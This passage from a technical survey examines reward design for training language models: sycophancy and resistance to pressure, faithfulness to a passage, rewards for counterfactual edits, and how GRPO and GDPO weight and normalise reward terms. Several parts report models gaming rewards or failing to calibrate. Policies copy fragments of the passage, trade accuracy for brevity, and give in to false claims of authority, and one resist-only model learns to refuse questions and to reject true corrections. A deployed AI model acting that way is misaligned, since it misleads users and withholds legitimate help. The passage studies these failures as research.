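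The model's accuracy without any context was 70.9%, so a model that ignored hints would have scored about the same with correct ones. The trained model scored 14.5 points lower, so it seems to have learned to go against hints. The same training lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy with correct hints much less, from 98.1% to 95.4%. Prompts can also overcorrect. *SWAY* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction against sycophancy made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree with the user than they were without it.

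### Why a difference needs a direction

An obvious repair is to add a term that pays the model for giving different answers to opposing passages. This has the same gap as the formal definition of evidence responsiveness, which doesn't specify a direction. The table compares three policies on the basic-income question, none of which reacts to pressure:

| Policy | Passage for basic income | Passage against | Answers differ | Answers that match the passage |
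|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the passage | Supports it | Opposes it | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Always supports | Supports it | Supports it | No | 1 of 2 |
| Argues against the passage | Opposes it | Supports it | Yes | 0 of 2 |

The first and last policies tie on difference, but counting matches ranks all three correctly. If $s(C)$ is the position that passage $C$ supports, a directional term is

$$r(y, C) = \mathbb{1}[\,\text{the position of } y = s(C)\,].$$

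This requires a record of $s(C)$ for every passage before training starts. The terms $R_c$ and $R_{\mathrm{pos}}$ use the model's own baseline answer as that record, which may be wrong because the model misread the passage. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the answer first and then writing a passage that supports it.

A directional term still can't help a completely stubborn policy, because all the completions in a group take the same position and get the same reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested conflicts between evidence and learned rules while controlling how strong the model's prior was, and found that the model was no more stubborn about rules it had met often.

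### Faithfulness to a passage as a reward

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, CANOE, built around answers chosen in advance. Contextual faithfulness means keeping to what a given passage supports, whether or not the passage is true.

They took about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity, such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o wrote a question and a passage from the facts, and the final entity served as the correct answer. This gave 10,000 training examples of four kinds:

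- The passage states the answer directly.
- The answer requires a chain of two to four facts.
- The prompt mixes passages from up to three examples in random order, so the model has to find the relevant one.
- The passage is counterfactual, meaning that a similar but false entity has replaced the true one.

The counterfactual passages matter most for training the model to follow the context over its memory. If a passage says that Super Mario comes from Italy, the correct answer in training is "Italy", and a model that answers from memory gets it wrong.

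Si and colleagues first tried rewarding only short answers that matched the record. The model learned to copy fragments of the passage and lost the ability to write full responses. So they had it write its reasoning, a long answer in complete sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three terms, each worth 0 or 1:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\,a_{\mathrm{short}} = a\,] + \mathbb{1}[\,a_{\mathrm{proxy}} = a\,] + \mathbb{1}[\,\text{correct format}\,].$$

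Here $a$ is the recorded answer and $a_{\mathrm{short}}$ is the short answer. To get $a_{\mathrm{proxy}}$, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and has a language model answer the question again. If the long answer contains the information in the passage, this second attempt should succeed.

Suppose the passage says Italy, and a completion gives "Italy" as its short answer but a long answer that never names a country. In the second attempt the model will probably answer "Japan" from memory, so the completion earns 2 points out of 3. With the true passage, the same long answer would probably earn all 3, because the answer from memory is correct. The proxy term therefore works best on counterfactual passages. It also doesn't penalise invented details, as long as the main answer is still recoverable.

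Si and colleagues tested the result on eleven datasets. The average score of Llama-3-8B rose from 47.7 to 70.3 when short answers had to match the reference exactly, and from 57.4 to 73.6 when they only had to contain it. The second comparison is fairer, because part of the first gain came from learning to answer briefly. On one dataset of factual questions, before training, 59.3% of the model's responses contained the right answer but only 11.4% matched it exactly.

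Long answers also improved, but less. The share of news summaries in which an automatic checker found no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. Training with ordinary GRPO on the same data produced short answers almost as good as the full method's, but it lowered the quality score for long answers from 64.3 to 23.5, while the full method raised it to 79.7. Replacing the counterfactual examples with factual ones lowered the exact-match average on short tasks from 67.7 to 62.6. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) uses the same kind of entity substitution to build a training dataset for models that answer from retrieved documents.

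A model can give an answer that matches a passage from memory, without using the passage. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on the original document separately from how the model responds when the answer-critical evidence in it changes. CANOE's counterfactual test sets allow a similar check. On one of them, ConFiQA, CANOE raised exact matches from 49.2% to 73.5%.

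### When the passage is wrong

Si and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 96.3% of one set of factual questions correctly without a passage, but followed only 47.5% of the counterfactual passages it was given. They count this as a failure of faithfulness, although a user who wanted the truth would prefer the model not to follow those passages.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, start from the opposite failure. In May 2024 a search engine told users to put glue in pizza sauce, which was faithful to the joke it had retrieved. Pham and Tran argue that no fixed rule for choosing between passage and memory can work everywhere. They score a system by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If a share $\pi$ of passages is right, a fixed rule scores

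$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S_{\mathrm{right}} + (1-\pi)\, S_{\mathrm{wrong}}.$$

The passage-following methods tested on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B typically scored about 70 on right passages and −65 on wrong ones. Without any passage, the model scored about −1 because it was right and wrong almost equally often. With these scores, following the passage beats ignoring it only if more than about 47% of passages are right. A system that knows $\pi$ can switch rules at that point, which a system trained to a single rule can't do.

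Disagreement between the model and the passage doesn't show which is right either. AdaCAD, a decoding method, pushes the answer harder towards the passage the more the passage changes the model's predictions. When the passage was wrong, the average push was 0.375 on questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on the others, so the strength of the push didn't help identify which source was right. On 267 wrong passages for questions the model could answer correctly by itself, it gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD.

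Pham and Tran's system has the model write down what it knows as separate notes, estimates how likely each note is to be true, and combines these estimates with a value of $\pi$ that the developer supplies. It then abstains unless one answer is more than 50% likely. With $\pi$ set to the true share, it scored 45.3 overall on Qwen and 35.0 on Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. The gains disappeared when the model didn't know the answer. In practice, a developer would also have to estimate $\pi$, which the benchmark fixes.

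They kept the language model frozen, but the argument applies to rewards too. CANOE treats every passage as correct, so it trains a policy for the case where $\pi$ is 1. A developer could instead reward the true answer on a mixture of right and wrong passages. The policy would then learn how much to rely on passages in that mixture, and would rely on them too much or too little if the mixture in deployment differed. Adding cues about reliability to the prompts, as Yang and Yeung did with their witnesses, gives the policy a basis for deciding when to rely on a passage.

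### Rewarding the right change after an edit

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) rewards a model both for keeping its answer after an irrelevant edit and for changing it correctly after a relevant one. Zhang generates small worlds made of facts, rules and priorities between rules, and a deterministic program works out the consequences. Because the program determines what each context supports, the reward needs neither an NLI classifier nor a language model as judge.

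In one example, Alice is an apprentice who wants to enter an archive during an emergency rescue. Rule 1 forbids apprentices to enter. Rule 2 permits entry during a rescue, and it takes priority over rule 1, so Alice may enter. Four kinds of edit then test what the model understands:

| Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Reorder the facts and rules | Still permitted |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Still permitted |
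| Remove the emergency | Forbidden |
| Remove the priority of rule 2 | Unresolved conflict |

The model compares the original world with the edited one and fills in a record with five fields. It names the kind of edit and lists the changes to the answer, to the supporting facts and rules, to the status of each argument, and to the attacks between arguments. The central part of Zhang's reward depends on whether the edit was relevant:

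$$A_{\mathrm{class}} = \begin{cases} \eta^{I}_{\mathrm{fam}} A_{\mathrm{fam}} + \eta_{\mathrm{same}} A_{\mathrm{same}} + \sum_k \eta_k E_k & \text{if the edit was irrelevant,} \\[4pt] \eta^{C}_{\mathrm{fam}} A_{\mathrm{fam}} + \eta_{\mathrm{chg}} A_{\mathrm{chg}} + \eta_{\mathrm{prs}} A_{\mathrm{prs}} & \text{if the edit was relevant.} \end{cases}$$

$A_{\mathrm{fam}}$ rewards correctly classifying the edit as relevant or irrelevant. After an irrelevant edit, $A_{\mathrm{same}}$ rewards reporting an unchanged answer, and each $E_k$ rewards leaving a change field empty. After a relevant edit, $A_{\mathrm{chg}}$ rewards reporting a changed answer, and $A_{\mathrm{prs}}$ rewards filling in the change fields. The $\eta$ values are fixed weights.

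$A_{\mathrm{prs}}$ checks only that the fields are filled in, not that their contents are right, so by itself it has the same weakness as requiring only that the answers differ. Other terms in the total reward address this by giving exact and partial credit for the contents. The total also includes a score for naming the exact kind of edit and a penalty for confusing relevant edits with irrelevant ones.

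Zhang compared this reward with two simpler ones. The exact-match reward is given mainly for a record that is right in every field, and the answer-only reward checks only the change in the answer. All three Qwen3-1.7B runs continued from the same model, which had already been trained on the exact-match reward. The test set had 240 pairs, 60 for each kind of edit.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Exact match | Answer only | New reward |
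|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit correct | 24.2% | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| Relevance correct | 29.2% | 26.7% | 37.5% |
| Answer change correct | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |

The new reward did best on the first two measures and slightly worse on the third, but the totals don't show how badly the model failed on irrelevant edits. It named the edit correctly for 48 of 60 priority changes and 33 of 60 changes to supporting facts. These 81 cases account for its entire score of 33.8%, so it must have named none of the irrelevant edits correctly. Its relevance score was also below the 50% that a model would get by calling every edit relevant. At this size, the reward improved the model's recognition of changes, but the model learned almost nothing about invariance.

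Qwen3-4B gave more useful results. These are averages over three runs per reward, starting from a model with supervised training on the task.

| Qwen3-4B | Exact match | Answer only | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit correct | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Relevance correct | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Answer change correct | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| Support change correct | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
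| All change fields correct | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| Groups with equal rewards | 44.2% | 31.7% | 10.8% |

The exact-match reward was still slightly better for naming the edit and judging its relevance. Answer-only training improved the answer field, partly by making the model report changes more often, including after irrelevant edits. The new reward kept most of both advantages. The bottom row suggests that it helped because partial credit separated near misses from complete failures, whereas exact matching gave identical rewards within nearly half of the groups.

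However, fully correct change fields improved by only about one point. On unfamiliar types of world, Qwen3-1.7B named the edit correctly 25.8% of the time under both the exact-match reward and the new one, which is close to chance. Zhang's task also grades descriptions of changes written with both worlds in view, so a model might learn to describe changes well and still answer inconsistently when it sees each world in a separate conversation.

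### Where evidence ends and pressure begins

Zhang's solver can distinguish relevant edits from irrelevant ones because the rules define relevance, but ordinary conversation has no such rules. Suppose a model says that two drugs are safe together. One doctor objects that both depend on the same liver enzyme, so one drug can slow the breakdown of the other. Another doctor objects but gives no reason beyond being a doctor. The stipulation by Mohsin and colleagues would class the point about the enzyme as evidence and the appeal to being a doctor as pressure.

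The title isn't worthless, though. Suppose the model is 70% confident in its answer, there is one alternative, and doctors are right about such questions 90% of the time. If a real doctor picks the alternative, the odds in its favour become

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 3.9,$$

or about 79%, and the model should switch. But anyone can type "I'm a doctor". If half of the people who make the claim are guessing between the two answers, such claims are right only 70% of the time, and the odds drop to 1. How much a title should count therefore depends on who uses the system and whether anyone checks.

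In the five-term dataset, the student and the laureate assert the same opinion with both passages, so the user's title is no evidence of which answer is right. Ignoring titles is correct for that data, but it would be too strict for a service that had verified its users' credentials.

A mechanism is different because the model can compare it with what it knows about enzymes, but a mechanism can also be wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that detailed but incorrect reasoning is especially likely to make models give in. A reward that treated every mechanism as evidence would teach the policy to accept fluent mistakes, so the label should depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

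Basta and colleagues divide the grounds for a claim into none, uncheckable and checkable. A title falls under the first heading and a citation that the model can't look up under the second. They tested seven models on questions that each model answered consistently, with users who pushed towards the right answer when the model was wrong and towards a wrong one when it was right. They measured discrimination by

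$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is how often the model yields to a user who is right, $F$ is how often it yields to one who is wrong, and $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model with rates of 80% and 20% has a $d'$ of 1.68. If it becomes more reluctant and the rates fall to 50% and 5%, $d'$ is 1.64. It gives in to wrong users far less often but is no better at telling them from right ones.

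Two GPT-6 models had a $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8 and yielded to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B yielded to them in 96–100%. Five of the seven models yielded more readily when users cited sources than when they simply disagreed, and citations made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The wrong users cited invented textbooks and the right users cited real ones, so the task should have been easier for a model that recognised real titles.

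Instructing models to change an answer only for reasons that survive re-examination mostly made them more reluctant to change answers. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which Llama accepted corrections from users who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna yielded less to both groups but was no better at telling them apart.

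An objection can be useful even if it contains no evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that a bare challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has room to reason before answering again. The challenge prompts the model to recheck evidence it already had. Requiring the same answer before and after every challenge would suppress these corrections.

Somebody still has to decide which cues should count, and in most training sets the author does this by writing the prompts. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* leaves the decision to the model, which first quotes the parts of the prompt that it classifies as pressure or relevant information. The method then reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the information. When the user and the passage supported different answers, the method raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 44.0% to 58.2%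 and reduced the share that followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. The test used clear cases, with pressure and passage in separate parts of the prompt, so it doesn't show how a model would classify the doctor's title.

Another option is to move the credential out of the user's message. In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, models acting as customer-support agents were allowed to change an account only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without valid confirmation, including Llama, which had given in to nearly everyone on the factual questions. This task is much simpler than judging medical advice, but the result suggests that models handle a credential better when it comes through a channel the user can't write to.

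### Training to resist and to accept

A developer with reference answers can avoid classifying cues altogether and reward whichever response leads to the right answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, did this with trivia questions. Two language models debated each question for up to four turns, and at each turn the program generated several alternative replies, which formed a tree. The score of a reply $y$ was

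$$s(y) = \mathrm{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in \mathrm{children}(y)} s(y'),$$

so a reply earned credit for being correct and for leading to correct replies later. Pairs of alternative replies with different scores became training data for DPO, after a round of supervised training on the better replies. Some pairs taught the model to keep a right answer and others to give up a wrong one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on each kind alone and on an equal mixture.

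| Training | 8B keeps a right answer | 8B accepts a correction | 70B keeps a right answer | 70B accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The models are Llama-3.1 in two sizes, and the rows for trained models average three runs. Training only to resist made both models nearly impossible to correct. When told that Martin Peters had scored in the 1966 World Cup final, one of these models replied that the goal was an own goal by a German player. The 70B model didn't even get better at keeping right answers, and in a separate test some of its runs had learned to refuse questions. Training on the balanced mixture produced better resistance than training only to resist, so the two goals needn't compete.

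Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the balanced 8B model switch answers. They could predict 96% of its decisions from six features, but only two had a significant effect: the probability the model gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. This is good protection against pressure, but it also suggests that the model would reject a true correction to which it gave a low probability, which is when outside evidence would help most.

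Sun and colleagues extended the balance to hints and documents. They took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint but wrongly after a misleading one, and paired the correct response with the wrong one. They then trained on each pair in all four versions of the prompt, weighted equally. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with misleading hints rose from 54.4% to 63.1%, about as much as under the one-sided training. Its accuracy with correct hints rose from 78.5% to 80.0% instead of collapsing.

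This training prevents blanket distrust, but it doesn't directly teach the model to use evidence. The preferred response is the same in every version, so a policy that ignored all context and solved the question alone would satisfy every pair. The results are consistent with this, since a correct hint raised Llama's accuracy over no hint by 9.0 points before training and 8.0 points after. To teach a model to depend on its context, the training data must also include prompts where the right answer changes with the evidence, as in CANOE's counterfactual passages and Zhang's relevant edits.

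## Weighting, scaling and combining the terms

Most decomposed rewards combine their terms in a weighted sum, $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$, where $r_k$ is the score on term $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The ratio of two weights determines how much of one term makes up for a loss in the other. In their main reward for long factual answers, Chen and colleagues gave precision a weight of 1 and relevance a weight of 0.1, so winning the judge's comparison added as much reward as a 0.10 increase in the precision term. A developer who thinks this gives relevance too much influence can lower its weight.

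This describes the total reward correctly, but GRPO standardises the total within each group before training on it, which changes how much influence each term has.

### Nominal and effective weights

Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of term $k$ within a group. The standard deviation measures the term's spread, or how much the completions differ on it. If $z_{k,i}$ is the number of standard deviations by which completion $i$ exceeds the mean on term $k$, then $r_{k,i} - \mu_k = \sigma_k z_{k,i}$. Substituting this into the GRPO advantage gives

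$$\hat A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_{k,i},$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the total. Every $z_k$ has a spread of 1, so the factor in front of it, $w_k\sigma_k/\sigma_R$, is the term's effective weight. A term's pull on the update depends on its nominal weight multiplied by its spread.

The table applies this to Chen and colleagues' weights, with made-up scores for four completions.

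| Completion | Precision term | Wins comparison | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.34 |

Precision has a spread of 0.1 and relevance a spread of 0.5. Multiplying these by the nominal weights of 1 and 0.1 gives 0.10 and 0.05, which become effective weights of 0.89 and 0.45 when scaled to unit length. Precision therefore has only twice the influence of relevance, although its nominal weight is ten times as large.

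The ratio varies between prompts. If all four completions have the same precision, relevance determines the whole advantage, however small its nominal weight. The ratio also changes during training, because a term stops varying between completions once the policy satisfies it every time.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes this as a bias towards rewards with high variance and warns that it encourages reward hacking. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *Two is better than one*. They trained models on maths problems without reference answers, using two signals: the share of the group that agreed with a completion's answer, which lies between 0 and 1, and the model's confidence in its own tokens, whose scale depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they added the two before standardising, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy suffered.

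### Standardising each term separately

The obvious repair is to standardise first and add afterwards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do this in three steps:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathrm{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

The last step uses all the completions in the training batch, not only those for one prompt. It keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds terms. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

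The basic example has two completions, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. One completion fails on both rewards. The other succeeds on one or both, so the totals are (0, 1) or (0, 2). The table leaves out the batch step.

| Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.707, +0.707) | (−0.707, +0.707) |
| (0, 2) | (−0.707, +0.707) | (−1.414, +1.414) |

The numbers are 0.707 rather than 1 because Liu and colleagues divide by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. With only two completions, GRPO preserves which one scored higher but not by how much. GDPO gives a stronger signal when one completion beats the other on both rewards.

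Standardising each reward separately doesn't distinguish every combination, though. Liu and colleagues write that it distinguishes between three completions that each have a total of 1 but earned it on different rewards, such as (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. But with equal weights, their formula gives all three an advantage of zero, because the standardised scores, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly.

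A plain sum trades the terms off against each other at the same rate on every prompt, but their effective weights vary. Decoupled normalisation keeps the effective weights in the ratio the developer chose, as long as every term varies within the group. The trade-off rate then changes between prompts, because one extra point on term $k$ adds about $w_k/\sigma_k$ to the advantage before the batch step, so a point counts for more when the completions score nearly alike on that term. If the term is worth 0 or 1, passing rather than failing adds $2w_k$ when half the group passes and about $4.1w_k$ when 15 of 16 completions pass. A completion therefore gets a heavy penalty for breaking a rule that nearly all the others follow.

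*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding fact about plain sums. If the other completions stay fixed, a completion's advantage depends only on its total. The paper treats this as lost information, though if the weights express the trade-off the developer wants, two completions with equal totals are equally good and should get the same advantage. The proof shows that the methods differ, but only experiments can show which one trains better models.

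### Results on tools, maths and code

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The figures for trained models come from a standard tool-calling benchmark and are averages over five runs.

| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
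| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did modestly better on both measures at both sizes. The 0.0% is more surprising. Skipping the division also gives the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1, yet the model never learned the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward has a range of six points and the format reward only one. Dividing by the group's spread at least enlarges the format differences in groups where every response gets the same correctness reward.

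For maths, a correct final answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens each earned 1 point. The table gives three models' results on AIME 2024, a hard maths competition.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
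| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row, but both methods made the models' answers much shorter and less accurate on AIME than before training. GDPO usually won on four other maths benchmarks too, but GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few cases, such as 85.2% against 84.3% for Qwen3-4B on AMC. The paper's summary that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" across all settings therefore slightly overstates the results. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the 2.9-point gap for the 7B model is less than one problem. Liu and colleagues averaged 16 answers per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs.

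For code, the 7B model was trained with one reward for passing test cases and another for staying within a length limit, and then with a third reward added for programs that run without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rate on test cases was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with about the same number of over-length answers. With three rewards, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's share of over-length answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its answers contained slightly fewer bugs.

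### When a small spread is only noise

Dividing a term by its spread enlarges small differences even when they are only noise, as happens with GRPO's total. In this example, two of four completions are factually correct, and their scores for pressure resistance, $R_p$, differ by at most 0.01. Both terms have a weight of 1, and the last column leaves out the batch step.

| Completion | Correct | $R_p$ | GRPO | Decoupled |
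|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.97 | +0.99 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.98 | +1.01 | +2 |
| C | 0 | 0.97 | −1.01 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 0 |

Decoupled normalisation gives A and D the same advantage, although A is right and D is wrong. This happens because two NLI scores differ by 0.01, a difference that a change of wording could easily produce.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. For a given amount of noise, the minimum error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the reward's standard deviation quadruples it. The proof doesn't cover rewards with several terms, but decoupled normalisation divides each term by its standard deviation, as GRPO does with a single reward.

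A plain sum can have this problem too, but only when the larger terms tie or nearly tie, whereas under decoupled normalisation it can happen whenever the small term varies at all. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language model agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, the success reward is constant, and a tiny extra reward meant to guide learning can supply most of the spread. Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges that extra reward, and the paper found that this division alone made the difference between catastrophic and harmless runs.

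A developer could limit the damage with a larger constant in the denominator. If the constant were 0.05 in the example, the standardised $R_p$ scores would shrink from ±1 to about ±0.09, and the ranking would again depend on correctness. The constant should roughly match the size of the noise, which a developer could estimate by scoring several paraphrases of the same answer. A constant that is too large also suppresses real differences.

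### Why lower weights did little and gating did more

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lower weight on length would make the policy put correctness first. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with four different length weights. They then repeated the experiment with gating, paying the length reward only for correct answers:

$$\tilde r_{\mathrm{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within the limit and correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

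These are the AIME results for GDPO.

| Length weight | Accuracy, no gate | Over the limit, no gate | Accuracy, gate | Over the limit, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length weight made little difference. Liu and colleagues say this is because writing a short answer is much easier than solving a competition problem. In their training runs, the smaller DeepSeek model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

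Lowering the length term's weight doesn't stop the policy from learning to be brief, and effective weights may explain why. At any positive weight, a shorter response gets a higher reward than an equally correct long one. Once nearly every completion is within the limit, the length term doesn't vary within most groups, so halving its weight has no effect in those groups.

The gate changes which answers earn a reward. With both weights at 1, the totals are as follows.

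| Completion | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Without the gate, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. The policy then learns only to be brief from groups where every completion is wrong, which are common on hard problems. The gate prevents such groups from affecting the update.

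Gating raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of over-length answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weights have more predictable effects with the gate. This seems right for GRPO, because the share of over-length AIME answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the length weight fell. For GDPO, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and accuracy didn't improve.

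Their averages over all five maths benchmarks also give a rough idea of how much each change contributed. At a length weight of 0.25, they are:

| Average accuracy | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.8% | 70.6% |
| GDPO | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The gate added nearly 2 points, and decoupled normalisation added about half a point. At a length weight of 1, however, the gate raised GDPO's average from 68.8% to 70.4% but left GRPO's at 68.3%, so the gate's benefit depends on the other settings.

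Gating also has drawbacks. The policy learns about the gated term only from completions that pass the gate, so a policy that is rarely correct gets little training in conciseness. Errors in the correctness check also affect two terms instead of one.

The condition can be something other than correctness, such as length. Ye and colleagues, who trained models to caption images, counted the score for good language only if the caption's length was within a set range relative to a reference caption. They preferred this to a penalty that grows with the difference in length, because that would push captions towards the reference length before the model had explored alternatives.

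A gate could also help in a reward against sycophancy. If the reward for matching the baseline answer depended on the completion being factually correct, a policy would gain nothing by repeating a false baseline under pressure. But this would require reference answers and wouldn't work for matters of opinion.

### The dispute over per-term standardisation

In his book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a search agent on five reward terms: overlap with the correct answer (F1), grounding in the retrieved sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. A gated sum of these terms worked, and Verma recommends it over the four versions he tried that standardised each term separately, none of which matched it. His method for standardising the terms separately is called GDPO, like the NVIDIA method of Liu and colleagues. He distinguishes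 the two methods but describes the same central step.

He offers two explanations. One is that the correctness signal becomes diluted. If a reward adds five uncorrelated, standardised terms with equal weights, each accounts for a fifth of the variance in the advantage. With two terms, each accounts for half. Correctness was one of two or three terms in Liu and colleagues' experiments but one of five in Verma's. Changing the weights can fix dilution, since doubling the weight on F1 would bring its share back to half.

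Verma's other explanation is that the terms are correlated, so their updates contradict each other. This applies only when the correlation is negative, so that improving one term tends to worsen another, because positively correlated terms reinforce each other. In Verma's agent, a thorough search tended to improve the answer but also raise the cost. In a plain sum, a cost term with a small spread has little influence. After standardisation it can offset F1 equally, as in the example where (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) cancelled exactly.

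The runs don't justify Verma's description of the result as "a clean negative". One version crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory at about step 213. The successful run also used Clip-Cov, which limits updates on the tokens that most reduce the variety of the policy's output, so its stability may not have come from the reward alone.

Other teams found benefits. Zhu, Su and Liu used the same per-term standardisation under another name in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026), with one reward for format and one for identifying the aircraft, flower or car in an image. Accuracy was 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than with GRPO in all six comparisons, but they fixed the random seeds, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. Ye and colleagues (May 2026) also report an improvement over GRPO, with three continuous scores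 for precision, coverage and language.

Also in May 2026, Joarder and colleagues found that decoupling corrected the tenfold dominance of the confidence signal, but the policy still degenerated at around step 240. When they also penalised the tokens that reduced variety most, a 1.5B model kept about 89% of its best score on a maths benchmark at the end of training, while models trained on either signal alone fell to 0%.

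These findings could all be right. Decoupling should help when a few useful terms have very different scales, as in Joarder and colleagues' experiment. It should hurt when the reward adds many secondary terms to correctness or when some of those terms oppose correctness, both of which were true of Verma's reward. It should also hurt when small differences in the secondary terms are mostly noise.

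Gating and decoupling can also be combined. A length reward that only correct answers can earn tends to rise and fall with correctness, so standardising it is less likely to make the two rewards conflict. Liu and colleagues got their best maths results from this combination. Verma also tried a gated version, but that was the run that ran out of memory.

A fair test would train the same agent on Verma's five terms with and without separate standardisation, keeping the gate and Clip-Cov in both conditions. It would need several runs per condition and at least one version with a higher weight on F1. Until someone runs this test, the evidence for gating is stronger than the evidence that decoupling is generally good or generally harmful.

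### Weights that enforce a limit

Sometimes a developer knows how much of a fault is acceptable but not what weight would achieve it. Safe RLHF handles this with its limit on average cost, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calls $\tau$.

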